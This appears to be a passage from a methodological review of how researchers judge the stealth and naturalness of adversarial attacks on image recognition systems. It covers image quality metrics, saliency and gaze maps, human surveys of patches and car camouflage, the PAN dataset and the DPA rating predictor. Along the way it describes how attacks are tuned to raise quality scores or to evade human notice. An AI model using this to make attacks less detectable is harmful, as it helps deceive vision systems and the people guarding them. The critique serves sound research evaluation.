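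Metrics also disagree with each other. In *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored seven digital attacks on 1,000 images, with every pixel change capped at 16. Four of the attacks show this disagreement: PGD, a basic method; MI-FGSM and MDCSMEF, which are more elaborate; and OPS, which fooled the most networks. DISTS, like LPIPS, compares deep network features. Lower is better in every column.

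| Attack | NIQE | LPIPS | DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8.29 | 0.155 | 0.172 |
| MI-FGSM | 13.08 | 0.289 | 0.215 |
| MDCSMEF | 7.08 | 0.214 | 0.236 |
| OPS | 6.75 | 0.293 | 0.276 |

OPS produced the cleanest images of the four attacks according to NIQE, but the worst according to LPIPS and DISTS. Dai and colleagues describe PGD's images as visually clean and OPS's as having visible artifacts, which agrees with LPIPS and DISTS, the full-reference metrics. But those two metrics also conflict with each other. MDCSMEF scores better than MI-FGSM on LPIPS and worse on DISTS, so the conclusion of a paper that reports only one metric can depend on which one it uses.

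Some conflicts between metrics have a plausible cause. *Anti-I2V* argues that PSNR and SSIM penalise colour changes that people barely notice, because both work on red, green and blue values. Its method had the worst SSIM of the six compared but the third-best LPIPS. The argument makes sense, and CIEDE2000 exists for much the same reason. But it also favours the paper's own method, and only human judgements could settle whether the colour changes are hard to see.

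### Optimising for the score

Attack software can adjust an image to improve its metric score. Nafi and colleagues do this openly in DASH, which combines several existing digital attacks. It searches for the mixture that minimises:

Loss = 1.3 · (confidence in the correct label) + 1.0 · (1 − SSIM)

The second term of DASH's loss rewards a high SSIM. In a test on one hardened network, DASH reached an SSIM of 0.94, compared with 0.83 for a rival attack called AdvAD. Because DASH optimizes for SSIM, this result mainly shows that the optimization worked. DASH also improved on AdvAD in LPIPS, which was not part of the loss. This is better evidence that DASH's changes are harder to notice, although two metrics can improve together without people noticing any difference.

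More deliberate optimisation can make an image's quality score unrelated to how the image looks. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) describes a 2022 method that raises the quality score of any image by adding the same noise pattern. Later versions fitted the noise to each image or hid it in textured areas. *SEGA* (2025) presents an attack of this type on no-reference metrics that does not need access to their internal workings.

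Learned similarity metrics are also vulnerable. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes a test in which a metric is used to determine which of two images is closer to a reference. An attacker searches for the small, bounded change to the reference that is most likely to reverse the result. To counter this, the paper builds metrics from networks trained to withstand such changes.

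A research paper may include a metric in its method's loss and then present the same metric as proof of stealth. This is a risk in research rather than in real attacks, since someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign has no reason to optimize its NIQE score. A metric left out of the loss is a fairer test, and asking people to judge the attack is fairer still.

### Saliency maps

Most of these metrics are aimed at perceptibility or picture quality. Saliency maps are aimed at conspicuousness, because they predict which parts of an image will draw people's eyes. A classic design measures how much each spot differs from its surroundings in brightness (I), colour (C) and the orientation of edges (O), then averages the three:

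S = [N(I) + N(C) + N(O)] / 3

N rescales each map and boosts those with a few strong peaks. A red dot gets a high value on a grey wall and a low one among red flowers.

In 2021, Bai and colleagues used saliency maps to argue that people would overlook their patches. Older patches showed up in the maps as obvious squares, while theirs could "hardly be identified". They then asked people to mark the images in which they noticed an artificial patch. Participants marked 37% of the images with the new patches, 90% or more of those with two older kinds, and 12% of natural images. The maps correctly indicated that the new patches were less noticeable than the older ones, but participants still marked images with the new patches about three times as often as natural images.

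That result shows that a patch's faint trace in a saliency map is poor evidence that people cannot find the patch. It doesn't prove the maps wrong, because the participants were searching for patches and a saliency map predicts where people look when they are not searching. The maps also don't account for the viewer's task, such as a driver's search for a stop sign.

Eye tracking gives a more direct test. A gaze map places a small blur around every point where a viewer's eyes rested and adds the blurs together:

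S(k, l) = (1/C) Σ exp(−[(k − fₖ)² + (l − fₗ)²] / σ²)

Here (fₖ, fₗ) is a recorded gaze point, σ sets the width of the blur, and C scales the total to 1. Li and colleagues recorded gaze while people looked at the PAN images. They found no sign that DAS, an attack designed to evade human attention, drew people's eyes differently from the other attacks (p = 0.967). The viewers knew they would have to rate each picture, which may have led them to inspect every car closely.

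Readers also need to check whether a map describes the attention of people or of a classifier. The *IAP* method uses Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's output. These maps look much like saliency maps, but they contain no information about where people look.

### When metrics are useful

Metrics allow tests that would be impractical with people. Software that designs a patch may need a score after each of hundreds of small adjustments, which is too often to run a survey. Dai and colleagues tested many attacks at a range of strengths, with 1,000 images each time. Anyone with the same files and software can also reproduce the scores, whereas a new group of participants would give somewhat different ratings.

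Image metrics work best for small changes to a single scene. If three versions of a patch differ only in strength, and a researcher measures the patch alone, PSNR will almost certainly rank them as people would. Halving the strength raises PSNR by 6 dB. Very small values of L∞ are also informative, since people can't see a change of one or two steps out of 255 in most pictures. Li and colleagues note that earlier research found that LPIPS agrees well with human judgement of digital attacks. Fazlija and colleagues doubt such metrics, but they are concerned with attacks that make larger changes. The earlier finding and their doubts could both be right if LPIPS is reliable only for small changes.

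A metric can also help researchers decide which images to show people. Fazlija and colleagues tried the AI model GPT-4o for this, and it consistently flagged altered images from four of their six attacks. They recommend it only as a preliminary screen. It would catch many obvious failures before anyone paid for a study, but images from the other two attacks could pass and still look altered to people.

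## Surveys that ask people how natural an artifact looks

In a naturalness survey, researchers show people pictures of an artifact and ask how natural or realistic it looks. The results come from human judgement, unlike those of image metrics, but they also depend on which pictures the researchers show, how they word the question and what answers they allow. Most surveys of physical attacks use one or more of four formats.

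| Format | What people do | What the result can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Call each picture natural or unnatural | The share of people who accept it | How natural it looks to them |
| Rating scale | Score each picture, for example from 1 to 7 | Degrees of naturalness | Which score counts as normal, unless people also rate ordinary objects |
| Choice between pairs | Pick the more natural of two pictures | Which one looks better, and how many people agree | Whether either looks normal |
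| Ranking or picking from a set | Put pictures in order, or choose the best few | The order within that set | Whether any of them looks normal |

### Yes-or-no questions

*Adversarial Camouflage* reports a survey of AdvCam, a method that disguises large changes as a natural style such as stains or wood grain. The 130 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They saw one picture at a time, in random order, and chose between "natural and realistic" and "not natural or realistic". Across 1,953 choices in total, they called AdvCam's pictures natural 80.7% of the time, compared with 77.3% for PGD, a digital attack that here changed each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255, and 19.0% for plain adversarial patches.

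The survey included no unaltered photographs as a control, although the team had started from 150 of them. AdvCam's 80.7% would be close to the best possible score if people accepted only 82% of unaltered photographs as natural, because some ordinary pictures of dustbins and cannons look odd too, but it would be much less impressive if they accepted 95%.

The survey also covered only digital images. When the team printed its attacks and photographed them, PGD needed changes of up to 128 to get a tree trunk classified as a street sign, and it failed on a sports jersey at every strength tested. The 77.3% therefore does not apply to printed PGD patterns. Participants also did not rate AdvCam's printed patterns, which the paper says people can hardly detect.

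### Is AdvCam more natural than PGD?

AdvCam's lead over PGD is 3.4 points. To see whether this could be chance, suppose that each of the three methods received a third of the choices, or 651. If a share p comes from n independent choices, its standard error, which is the typical size of the random error, is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

AdvCam: √(0.807 × 0.193 / 651) = 1.55 points

PGD: √(0.773 × 0.227 / 651) = 1.64 points

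Gap: √(1.55² + 1.64²) = 2.26 points

AdvCam's lead over PGD is 1.5 times its standard error. If people found the two methods equally natural, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time, so the survey does not show that either looks more natural. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point in PGD's favour to 8 points in AdvCam's. This is consistent with the paper, which claims only that AdvCam is as stealthy as PGD. AdvCam's lead over plain patches is 61.7 points, far too large to be due to chance.

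One of the calculation's two assumptions, an equal split of the choices, is probably not quite right, because the team removed failed attacks and was left with 132 PGD pictures, 101 patch pictures and 122 AdvCam pictures. If the choices followed those proportions, the standard error of the gap would be 2.2 points, which makes little difference. This split also reproduces the paper's printed margins (±1.53 points for AdvCam and PGD, ±1.68 for patches) to within 0.03 points, so those margins are almost certainly standard errors that treat every choice as independent.

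Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Each person made about 15 choices, or five per method. Someone who thinks that painted-looking textures are fake will probably reject most of the AdvCam pictures they see, so their five answers contain less information than answers from five different people. A standard correction replaces n with an effective number of choices:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

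Here m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 5 and an illustrative ρ of 0.3, the 651 choices carry about as much information as 296 independent ones. The standard error of the gap rises to 3.3 points, about as large as the gap itself.

A participant who calls nearly everything natural raises the shares for both AdvCam and PGD, and subtracting one share from the other removes most of that effect. Repeated answers from the same participant are a problem when that person reacts differently to AdvCam and to PGD, and the published totals do not show how many people did. Repeated answers about the same picture cause a similar problem, since the 355 pictures received between five and six answers each and came from only five categories of object.

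### Adding a real photograph

*Diffusion to Confusion* (Lin, Chu and colleagues, 2023) did include a benign control. The researchers made patches with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture in small steps. They printed the patches on T-shirts to hide the wearer from person detectors. In one part of their survey, 114 people judged whether patches and a real image looked natural. The counts in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

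| Picture | Called natural | People out of 114 |
|---|---|---|
| Person-hiding patch from 2019, with no attempt at naturalness | 2.63% | 3 |
| LAP (2021) | 0.01% | Probably 0 |
| NAP (2021) | 14.03% | 16 |
| Lin and colleagues' patch | 69.29% | 79 |
| Real image | 99.99% | Probably 114 |

The figures 0.01% and 99.99% cannot be exact shares of 114 people, because one person is 0.88% of the sample. They presumably mean 0% and 100%. Apparently, none of the respondents thought LAP's patch looked natural, although it was meant to go unnoticed by people.

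Lin and colleagues correctly stress that their patch came closest to the real image, but about 35 people rejected the patch, while almost nobody rejected the real image. Without the real image as a control, 69% might have looked like a nearly perfect score.

Two features of the survey's design probably helped Lin and colleagues' patch. First, before the questions, participants saw examples of what the researchers meant by a naturalistic patch. If these resembled the researchers' own pictures, which include dogs and cars, participants learned to accept that kind of picture. Second, the percentages are consistent with the survey having shown only one patch per method. If so, it measured opinions of four particular patches, and a different LAP or NAP patch could have done better.

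Even a perfect score would have limited meaning, because the real image only shows how people respond to an ordinary picture. An ordinary printed T-shirt would be a better control for something printed on a T-shirt. Participants in the 2025 survey of fake stop signs answered a more useful question, whether the sign was likely to appear in daily life.

### Rating scales

Ratings contain more information than yes-or-no answers, but researchers can lose it when they summarise the scores. *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (2021) describes a survey of DAS, the camouflage texture for cars, in which 106 people on a crowdsourcing platform scored naturalness from 1 to 10. The paper reports that 60.4% of participants believed DAS looked natural, compared with 43.4% for MeshAdv, 40.6% for UPC and 39.6% for CAMOU, an earlier car camouflage, but it does not give the average scores.

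These percentages correspond to 64, 46, 43 and 42 people out of 106, so they look like the shares of people who gave at least some minimum score, which the paper doesn't state. If the minimum was 5, the 60.4% could include many middling scores, while a minimum of 8 would make it an impressive result. DAS's lead of 17 points is about 2.5 times its standard error if we treat the two shares as independent, so it is probably real. The other three methods are too close to rank.

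The survey did not include an unaltered car, which also makes its other question hard to interpret. Participants had to identify the painted object from eight options, six of which were classes similar to the correct one. They chose correctly 49.6% of the time for DAS, 36.6% for MeshAdv and 27.4% for UPC, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. About half of the answers for DAS were wrong or "I cannot tell", though the paper presents this result as a success because the other attacks did worse. The paint may have made the car hard to recognise, or people might confuse it with the six similar classes even if it were unaltered.

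*Patch of Invisibility* (Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper, 2023) asked 40 people to rate nine patches from 1 to 7. Three came from the paper's own method, three from NAP and three from the 2019 method that did badly in Lin and colleagues' survey. The paper then converted each patch's average rating to a scale from 0 to 100. One patch scored exactly 0 and another exactly 100, which suggests the conversion set the worst patch to 0 and the best to 100.

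A conversion like that turns ratings into relative scores. The paper's own patches averaged 72.3. If the best of the nine patches had an average rating of 6.5 and the worst had 1.5, a score of 72.3 would mean a rating of about 5.1, well above the middle of the scale. If the best had only 3 and the worst 1.5, the same score would mean about 2.6, and people would have found every patch unnatural. The original averages would show how natural the patches looked to people. A score for a real image would also help, but the results table does not contain one, although the paper describes the survey as a comparison with authentic images as well as with other attacks.

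The wording of the question matters too. Lapid and colleagues told participants that a natural image shows the real world, with realistic scenes and "genuine lighting and structure". By that definition, a good photograph of a dog is natural wherever it appears, but an abstract print is not, even if it would look ordinary on a T-shirt. The definition therefore favors methods that imitate photographs, such as theirs and NAP, over the 2019 patches.

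*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) has a better survey design. It presents AdvWT, an attack that imitates natural damage to traffic signs. Thirty-two people rated images from 1 (highly unrealistic) to 5 (highly realistic). The images came in ten groups, each with a real sign and adversarial versions made by AdvWT and by two attacks that use laser light or shadows. The order was random, and participants did not know which method had produced which image. Each method received 320 ratings.

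The paper concludes that AdvWT closely matches real signs, and it reports an extremely small p-value for differences across the methods. That p-value does not support the conclusion, because odd-looking laser images alone can make it tiny, whatever people think of AdvWT. To show that AdvWT matches real signs, researchers would need to decide in advance what difference is negligible, perhaps 0.3 points, and show that the confidence interval for the gap stays below it. Since the attack imitates damage, the most informative control would be a real sign with real damage.

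Averages can also hide disagreement. A patch that everyone rates 4 out of 7 has the same average as one that half of people rate 1 and the other half rate 7. The second patch is riskier for an attacker, since one suspicious guard is enough to stop them. Researchers could show this disagreement by publishing the full distribution of scores.

### Pairs, rankings and votes

Choosing between two pictures is easier than giving a score, and it doesn't matter if one person's 4 is another person's 6. In another part of their survey, Lin and colleagues showed participants six pairs of patches, each made up of one of their own and one from NAP that targeted the same detector. On average, 80.8% of participants thought Lin and colleagues' patch was more natural, with a range of 64.0% to 93.0% across the pairs. Even the lowest figure, 73 people out of 114, is three standard errors above an even split.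 The comparison is also fairer than most because, according to Lin and colleagues, their patches weakened the detectors at least about as much as NAP's did.

Still, choices between adversarial patches cannot show that any of them looks normal. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn such choices into scores, makes the reason clear. It gives each picture a positive strength, a for picture A and b for picture B, and assumes:

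Probability that people choose A over B = a / (a + b)

If 93% of people choose A over B, A's strength is about 13 times B's. Multiplying both strengths by the same number leaves that probability unchanged, so the choices determine only the ratio. Two patches that look natural could therefore produce the same results as two that look very unnatural. A ranking has the same limitation because it amounts to a set of choices between pairs.

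Including real images in a survey gives a baseline for comparison. If people cannot tell an adversarial patch from real pictures of the same kind, it should win about half of its comparisons with them. In another task, Lin and colleagues asked people to rank three pictures, including a real one, from most to least natural. A few participants ranked the adversarial patch above the real image, which shows some overlap but is far below half. The TnTs study's comparison with real images gives the same kind of baseline.

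In *Diff-NAT* (2026), Yan, Zou and colleagues showed 45 people patches from their own diffusion method and seven others, and each person picked the four that looked most natural. One of the team's own patches was the most popular, picked by 34 people (75.56%). Two patches tied for second, each picked by 17 people.

A score of 75.56% means that this share of participants included the patch among the four they had to pick from 16. It isn't the share who would have called the patch natural in a yes-or-no survey. If people had chosen at random, the average patch would have scored 25%. Even if every patch had looked absurd, there would still have been 180 votes and a winner. The survey included no real image for comparison.

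The format also makes each patch's score depend on the other patches in the set. Adding four excellent patches would lower the scores of all the others without changing how they look. Yan and colleagues report that all six of their patches finished in the top nine of 16. A random order would produce this only about 1% of the time, so it is reasonable evidence that participants preferred these six to the others.

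### A picture on its own or on a shirt

The patches in the surveys by Lin, Lapid and Yan and their colleagues are meant to be placed on a person to hide them from detectors. But participants judged each patch as a separate picture. A picture of a dog may look natural on its own and still look strange as a 40 cm square on someone's chest.

*Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage* (2022) argues that earlier attacks, including LAP, AdvCam, UPC and DAS, make the camouflage itself look natural, but that people can still easily spot it in the final scene. The paper is promoting an alternative, and its criticism concerns perceptibility or conspicuousness rather than naturalness. Li and colleagues' experiment gives more direct evidence, since participants' favourite pictures changed when they were asked to imagine them on a car.

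Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, point out that a picture of a dog's head looks natural on the front of a T-shirt but weird all over it. A single patch on the chest works only when the camera faces the wearer, so an attacker who wants to hide from other angles has to cover the whole garment. A picture that survey respondents rated natural as a single print may then look odd.

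AdvCaT, an adversarial clothing pattern, imitates digital camouflage, a texture that already covers whole garments. It can use only a limited set of colours, arranged in irregular clusters. In a survey, people rated how natural eight T-shirts looked on a seven-point scale. All eight appeared on the same garment model, so differences in cut or pose could not affect the scores. AdvCaT scored 4.89, while two common clothing textures scored 6.08 and 5.05.

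This survey is more informative than one that only compares attacks because it also includes two ordinary clothing textures. Neither got full marks, and their ratings differed by about a point. Hu and colleagues describe AdvCaT as close to everyday clothes. It scored only 0.16 points below the lower-rated ordinary texture, but 1.19 points below the other. This suggests that the shirt looks about as natural as some ordinary clothes that people find slightly odd.

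Viewing conditions can bias a comparison between attacks even when people see the artifact in place. Li and colleagues found that changes in these conditions affected some attacks more than others, so a survey that shows every attack from the same angle may still favour one of them.

### Who chooses the patches and the participants

Several of these surveys include NAP, with very different results. According to *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022), the method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) already trained to produce realistic pictures. NAP adjusts the numbers fed into the network instead of changing the patch's pixels directly, so the result stays close to the pictures the network can produce. TnTs use a similar approach to make patches that resemble flowers.

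Only 14% of Lin and colleagues' participants called the NAP patch natural. In the survey by Lapid and colleagues, three NAP patches scored 25, 54 and 100 out of 100, an average of 59.6, and the best of them was the highest-rated patch in the survey. Part of the difference comes from the measures, since one is a share of yes votes and the other is a rescaled rating. Much of it may come from the choice of patches, because a survey that included only one of Lapid and colleagues' three NAP patches could have rated NAP as poor or as the best, depending on which patch it used.

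This weakens Lapid and colleagues' claim that their own method looks more natural on average. Their three patches scored 58, 74 and 85, averaging 72, which is about 13 points higher than NAP's average. Without its lowest-scoring patch, NAP would have averaged 77. If each patch is treated as one sample of what its method can produce, the 13-point lead has a standard error of about 23 points. Surveying 4,000 people instead of 40 would barely reduce that error, because it comes from having only three patches per method. The finding that the 2019 patches look unnatural is fairly secure, because they scored at most 30 out of 100 in this survey and 2.63% in Lin and colleagues' survey.

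Authors choose which patches to show, and they have an interest in the result. AdvCam, DAS and AdvCaT each beat the other attacks in their own papers' surveys, as did the methods of Lin et al., Lapid et al. and Yan et al. This can happen without dishonesty. A method designed to look natural should do well, and one that lost its own survey might never be published. Teams also have more practice getting good pictures from their own software than from a rival's.

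In Lin and colleagues' own survey, 79 of 114 people called a patch from their method natural. *Diff-NAT* included two patches from the same method in its survey, under the name DM-NAP. At most 17 of the 45 participants can have picked each one, since only Yan and colleagues' winning patch was picked by more. The results are compatible because the surveys used different formats and tested different patches against different competitors, but they show that a naturalness score means little outside its own survey.

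The plain patches in the AdvCam survey and the 2019 patches in the surveys by Lin et al. and Lapid et al. were never meant to look natural, so they are easier to beat. Outscoring them shows only that trying to make an attack look natural had some effect. Comparisons with NAP are more demanding because its patches were designed to look natural.

The choice of participants can also bias results. Crowdsourcing sites, which were used for AdvCam and DAS, reach people outside the laboratory, but researchers have little control over how carefully participants look. Students and colleagues are easier to recruit, but those who work on machine learning may recognise an adversarial pattern that other people would take for bad graphic design. The participants in the *IAP* comparison had that background, so they were probably harder to fool. Colleagues may also know which pictures came from their own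 group and want them to win. Lin and colleagues say only that their participants had diverse backgrounds, and Yan and colleagues report only how many they had, so readers cannot judge how far either problem applies.

A team could reduce its influence over which pictures appear in the survey by making perhaps 50 patches with each method and having a computer pick 20 at random. If those 20 varied as much as the patches of Lapid and colleagues, the standard error of the gap would fall from about 23 points to about 9. Each participant could rate a few patches from every method, so the survey would not take anyone longer. To learn whether any of the patches looks normal, the team would still need to show them on shirts or signs, mixed with ordinary printed shirts or weathered signs.

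## The PAN dataset and models that predict human ratings

The PAN dataset of 2023 makes scores for different attacks easier to compare than separate surveys do. Li and colleagues put five attacks on the same simulated car and had one group of people rate all of them alongside harmless cars. They also trained a network to predict the ratings. Other researchers have since begun to use language models to rate naturalness, but there is less evidence that those scores match what people think.

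### How the dataset works

Li and colleagues made the images in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They rendered seven kinds of car: an unaltered one, one with harmless paintwork, and one for each of the attacks CAMOU, MeshAdv, UPC, AdvCam and DAS. Each kind appears at a crossroads and in a car park, by day and by night, at 5, 8 and 10 metres, and from eight directions at four heights:

7 kinds × 2 backgrounds × 2 light levels × 3 distances × 8 directions × 4 heights = 2,688 images

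Each attack came in ten versions, so its score did not depend on a single pattern. The CAMOU and MeshAdv versions targeted ten different recognition networks, and the UPC versions imitated ten different pictures. For AdvCam and DAS, the team combined two networks with five pictures. The team recreated all of the attacks themselves, and for UPC and AdvCam they had to find substitutes for the original pictures. The recreated attacks still cut a network's accuracy from 77% on unaltered cars to between 36% and 42%.

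The 126 participants each rated 320 images. Each image stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded about 60 gaze points per second. The screen then went dark, and the participant pressed a key from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Separating the two steps kept the act of rating from affecting where people looked. The participants gave 40,320 ratings in total, or 15 per image. After the team removed unreliable ratings, every image still had at least ten. An image's mean opinion score is the average of its remaining ratings.

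### Ratings, viewing conditions and gaze

On this scale, the unaltered cars averaged 3.93, just below "good", and the best-rated attack, MeshAdv, averaged 2.77, below "fair". UPC, AdvCam and DAS all imitate natural pictures but rated lower than MeshAdv, which does not, so imitation did not give them an advantage.

Cars looked more natural from farther away and in brighter light. The viewing angle also mattered, but the background made no detectable difference (p = 0.588). Li and colleagues found that changing the conditions could raise naturalness by up to 34.73%, which would take an attack rated 2.5 to about 3.4. People may also rate an ordinary car higher in daylight, so the attack didn't necessarily become harder to tell from one. It would be more useful for a defender to compare the ratings of the two under the same conditions.

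The ranking of two attacks could also change with distance and direction. UPC had a higher average score than AdvCam, but AdvCam scored higher at 10 metres and from two of the eight directions. Even 10 metres is close for a driver, since a car travelling at 50 km/h covers it in 0.7 seconds. The dataset has no images from the distances at which drivers usually first see another car.

Eye tracking showed that ratings were lower when people's gaze was more concentrated (p < .05) and when more of it fell on the car (p < .001). Li and colleagues suggest that attackers could make patterns look more natural by guiding people's eyes elsewhere.

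Distance could be a simpler explanation for at least part of the correlation between gaze on the car and lower ratings. Nearby cars fill more of the picture, so more of people's gaze lands on them, and they also got lower ratings. The team measured focus by adding up the gaze within the car's outline, without correcting for the outline's size. They also discarded 27.58% of the gaze data, partly because some people had looked at an area that seemed too small to be valid. This filter is questionable in a study of concentrated gaze.

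### What the raters were judging

Li and colleagues report in their supplement that they guided participants to rate whether a picture was "natural and beautiful" in a physical setting. A rusty van with a dented door is natural but not beautiful, and a show car with elaborate artwork may be the opposite. The ratings therefore mix naturalness with taste, and the scale's labels, which run from "bad" to "excellent", add to the problem. This wording could also explain some of the benefit of daylight.

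Participants also disagreed with each other. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between images:

ICC = (variance between images) / (variance between images + all other variance)

It was 0.22 at first and 0.34 after the team cleaned the data. If these figures describe single ratings, about a third of the variation in the cleaned ratings came from the images, and the rest came from differences between raters and from their inconsistency. Averaging k ratings reduces this noise, and a standard formula gives the reliability of the average:

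Reliability = k · ICC / (1 + (k − 1) · ICC)

With an ICC of 0.34, the average of ten ratings has a reliability of 0.84, so the averages are fairly dependable even though individuals disagree. Li and colleagues do not say whether 0.34 refers to single ratings or averages, but it must be single ratings. If the averages had a reliability of 0.34, no model could be expected to correlate with them above √0.34, or 0.58, but the team's model reached 0.75.

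The increase in agreement from 0.22 to 0.34 is less reassuring than it looks. After excluding three people who gave the same score more than 80% of the time, the team removed the ratings that agreed least with everyone else's, which raises agreement even if the people who disagreed were paying attention. The team published how many people chose each score, so other researchers can examine the remaining disagreement.

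All the participants came from a university campus, and their average age was 22. Older people who drive every day might react differently to a car covered in cartoon faces. Each participant also saw 320 images, of which about 229 showed an attack and only 46 showed an unaltered car. Seeing so many attacks could make the unaltered cars look better by comparison, or make the attacks seem less strange.

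Finally, the cars are computer graphics. A rendered pattern has no paper edges, bubbles or fading ink, so a printed version could look worse. People may also judge a real photograph more strictly, or look at it differently.

### Rating ten images instead of 384

Few teams can collect ratings for 384 images of every attack. Li and colleagues therefore proposed the Physical Naturalness Assessment Protocol (PNAP), which uses ten images per attack. They stopped varying a viewing condition if the attacks ranked in the same order at each of its settings, or if the differences could be due to chance. The ten images show each attack from two heights and five directions, all at a distance of 5 metres, at a crossroads and in daylight.

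A team that follows PNAP collects ratings from 1 to 5 for these ten views. Because the list is fixed, researchers can't pick flattering angles. The team can claim an improvement if its attack's average rating is higher than that of every older attack and an analysis of variance gives p < .05. This test checks whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain.

The choice of views is harder to defend. PNAP fixes the distance at 5 metres on the grounds that distance does not affect the result, but the main paper reports that UPC and AdvCam swapped places in the ranking at 10 metres. Both camera heights also give steep views, with pitches of 67.5° and 90°. A standard classifier recognised none of the unaltered cars at 90°, so the camera was probably directly overhead, where a drone might be but a driver would not.

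The main paper reports that cars looked most natural at a pitch of 0° and a yaw (the direction around the car) of 90°, but the supplement lists no pitch of 0°. If the two labels were swapped, the most natural view was also from overhead, and the 34.73% is less relevant to traffic.

PNAP's test for success also doesn't require a comparison with an unaltered car, so a new attack could pass with a score of 3.1, far below 3.93.

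### Photographs of a toy car

The toy-car photographs form a second set, PAN-phys. Li and colleagues used a toy because painting real cars would have been expensive. They took the 504 photographs with a phone in three places in their laboratory, covering the same seven kinds of car from 24 angles. People rated the photographs in the same way as the simulated images.

These ratings could show whether the simulator's results hold for real objects. MeshAdv might lose its lead when printed on paper, or the gap between attacks and the unaltered car might grow. Li and colleagues used the photographs mainly to test models that predict ratings and left the statistical comparison of the two sets for future work, but they released the ratings, so others could make it. A toy is a limited stand-in for a real car, because people may judge whether it looks like a real car as well as whether its paint looks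 normal.

### A network that predicts the ratings

Li and colleagues call their predictor Dual Prior Alignment (DPA). In interviews, some participants said that they hesitated between two neighbouring ratings and had formed a vague idea of what each rating meant. DPA imitates this. A standard image network, ResNet50, turns an image x into a list of numbers f(x). DPA also learns a list z for each rating from 1 to 5, and it compares f(x) with all five. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. DPA converts the results into a probability for each rating ℓ, and the predicted score ŷ is their weighted average:

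p_ℓ = exp(cos(f(x), z_ℓ)) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f(x), zⱼ))

ŷ = Σ ℓ · p_ℓ

Because the cosine stays between −1 and 1, the formula as printed never gives a probability close to 0 or 1, and it limits ŷ to between about 1.9 and 4.1. DPA can still rank images, but it could not predict an average human rating of 1.5 or 4.5.

Training reduces a combination of three errors:

L = L_S + 8 · L_R + 3 · L_A

- L_S is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual mean opinion scores.
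- L_R = Σ p_ℓ · log(p_ℓ / r_ℓ), where r_ℓ is the share of people who gave rating ℓ. It is zero when DPA predicts the full spread of ratings correctly.
- L_A = ‖A − S‖², where S is the map of where people looked and A is a map of the parts of the image that most affect DPA's output.

The third term discourages shortcuts such as relying on the background, which cannot explain why one car looks stranger than another in the same place. Li and colleagues found that other networks based their predictions partly on the background. ResNet50 alone reached a rank correlation of 0.69 with the human ratings. Adding either L_R or L_A raised it to between 0.71 and 0.72, and adding both raised it to 0.75.

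The table shows how well that result holds for other images. The last column is calculated from DPA's correlations, again assuming that scores are roughly bell-shaped.

| Test images | DPA | Best other trained model | Random pairs that DPA would put in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cars of kinds seen in training | 0.75 | 0.73 | 78% |
| Simulated cars of a kind not seen in training | 0.55 | 0.49 | 69% |
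| Photographs of the toy car | 0.43 | 0.40 | 65% |

The second row is the relevant one for a researcher with a new attack. SSIM's correlation in the same simulator was 0.46, so DPA's advantage there is modest. All of these tests involve cars, and a shirt or a road sign would differ more from the training data.

Three years later, some researchers still use the metrics that Li and colleagues advised against. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) presents a patch for visible and infrared cameras. To support its claim that the patch is stealthy, the paper reports an SSIM of 0.975 and an LPIPS of 0.065, compared with 0.946 and 0.092 for an earlier patch. It does at least measure the patched region rather than the whole picture.

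### Using the predictor to improve an attack

A predictor can do more than grade finished attacks. Li and colleagues added DPA to the software that designs DAS patterns, so that the search minimised:

(original DAS loss) − γ · (naturalness predicted by DPA)

A larger γ gives naturalness more weight. The researchers tried values of 1, 2 and 3 and asked 11 new participants to rate the results with PNAP. Each person rated 70 images, including the original DAS pattern and three variants without DPA.

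With γ = 1, naturalness did not detectably change. With γ = 2, it rose by 18.93% over the original DAS (F = 12.05, p < .001). Li and colleagues also report a significant gain for γ = 3, but their F value of 3.82, with 1 and 110 degrees of freedom, corresponds to p ≈ 0.053, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. They report the same 18.93% gain for γ = 2 and γ = 3 even though one F value is three times the other, so one of the percentages may be a copying error.

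The result for γ = 2 is still useful evidence, because people who had no part in training DPA preferred what it helped to design. The version the team highlights was also slightly better at fooling the network. However, the plotted averages for all the versions range only from about 1.9 to 2.6 out of 5. DAS was one of the attacks in PAN, so DPA was presumably trained on human ratings of it. Improving an attack that was not in DPA's training data would be a harder test.

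### Language models as judges

A language model that accepts images can rate them cheaply and without any training on human scores. Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of a full human study of one digital attack at about £215, compared with $4.90 for GPT-4o to rate nearly 3,000 images.

The largest of these checks compared GPT-4o with 346 people, using a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). GPT-4o gave negative scores to between 89% and 95% of the altered images for four of the attacks, 61% for a fifth, and 29% for the sixth, AdvPP. The human raters found AdvPP the subtlest of the six but still gave its images an average of −0.52. GPT-4o's average was +0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, so it failed on the attack for which a researcher would most need a reliable judge.

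For physical attacks, *Unnoticed Yet Effective* (Xie, Ruan and colleagues, AAAI, 2026) introduces what it calls the first "human preference dataset" for camouflage. The dataset contains 5,000 images of camouflaged objects with naturalness scores, and GPT-4o supplied all the scores.

The team gave GPT-4o a detailed prompt to find the object, describe it and then score it. The prompt included example scores, such as 10 for a bus in plain purple paint and 0 for a car in a colourful test pattern. With these examples, the team showed GPT-4o what to count as natural, so some of the preferences in the dataset are the researchers' own.

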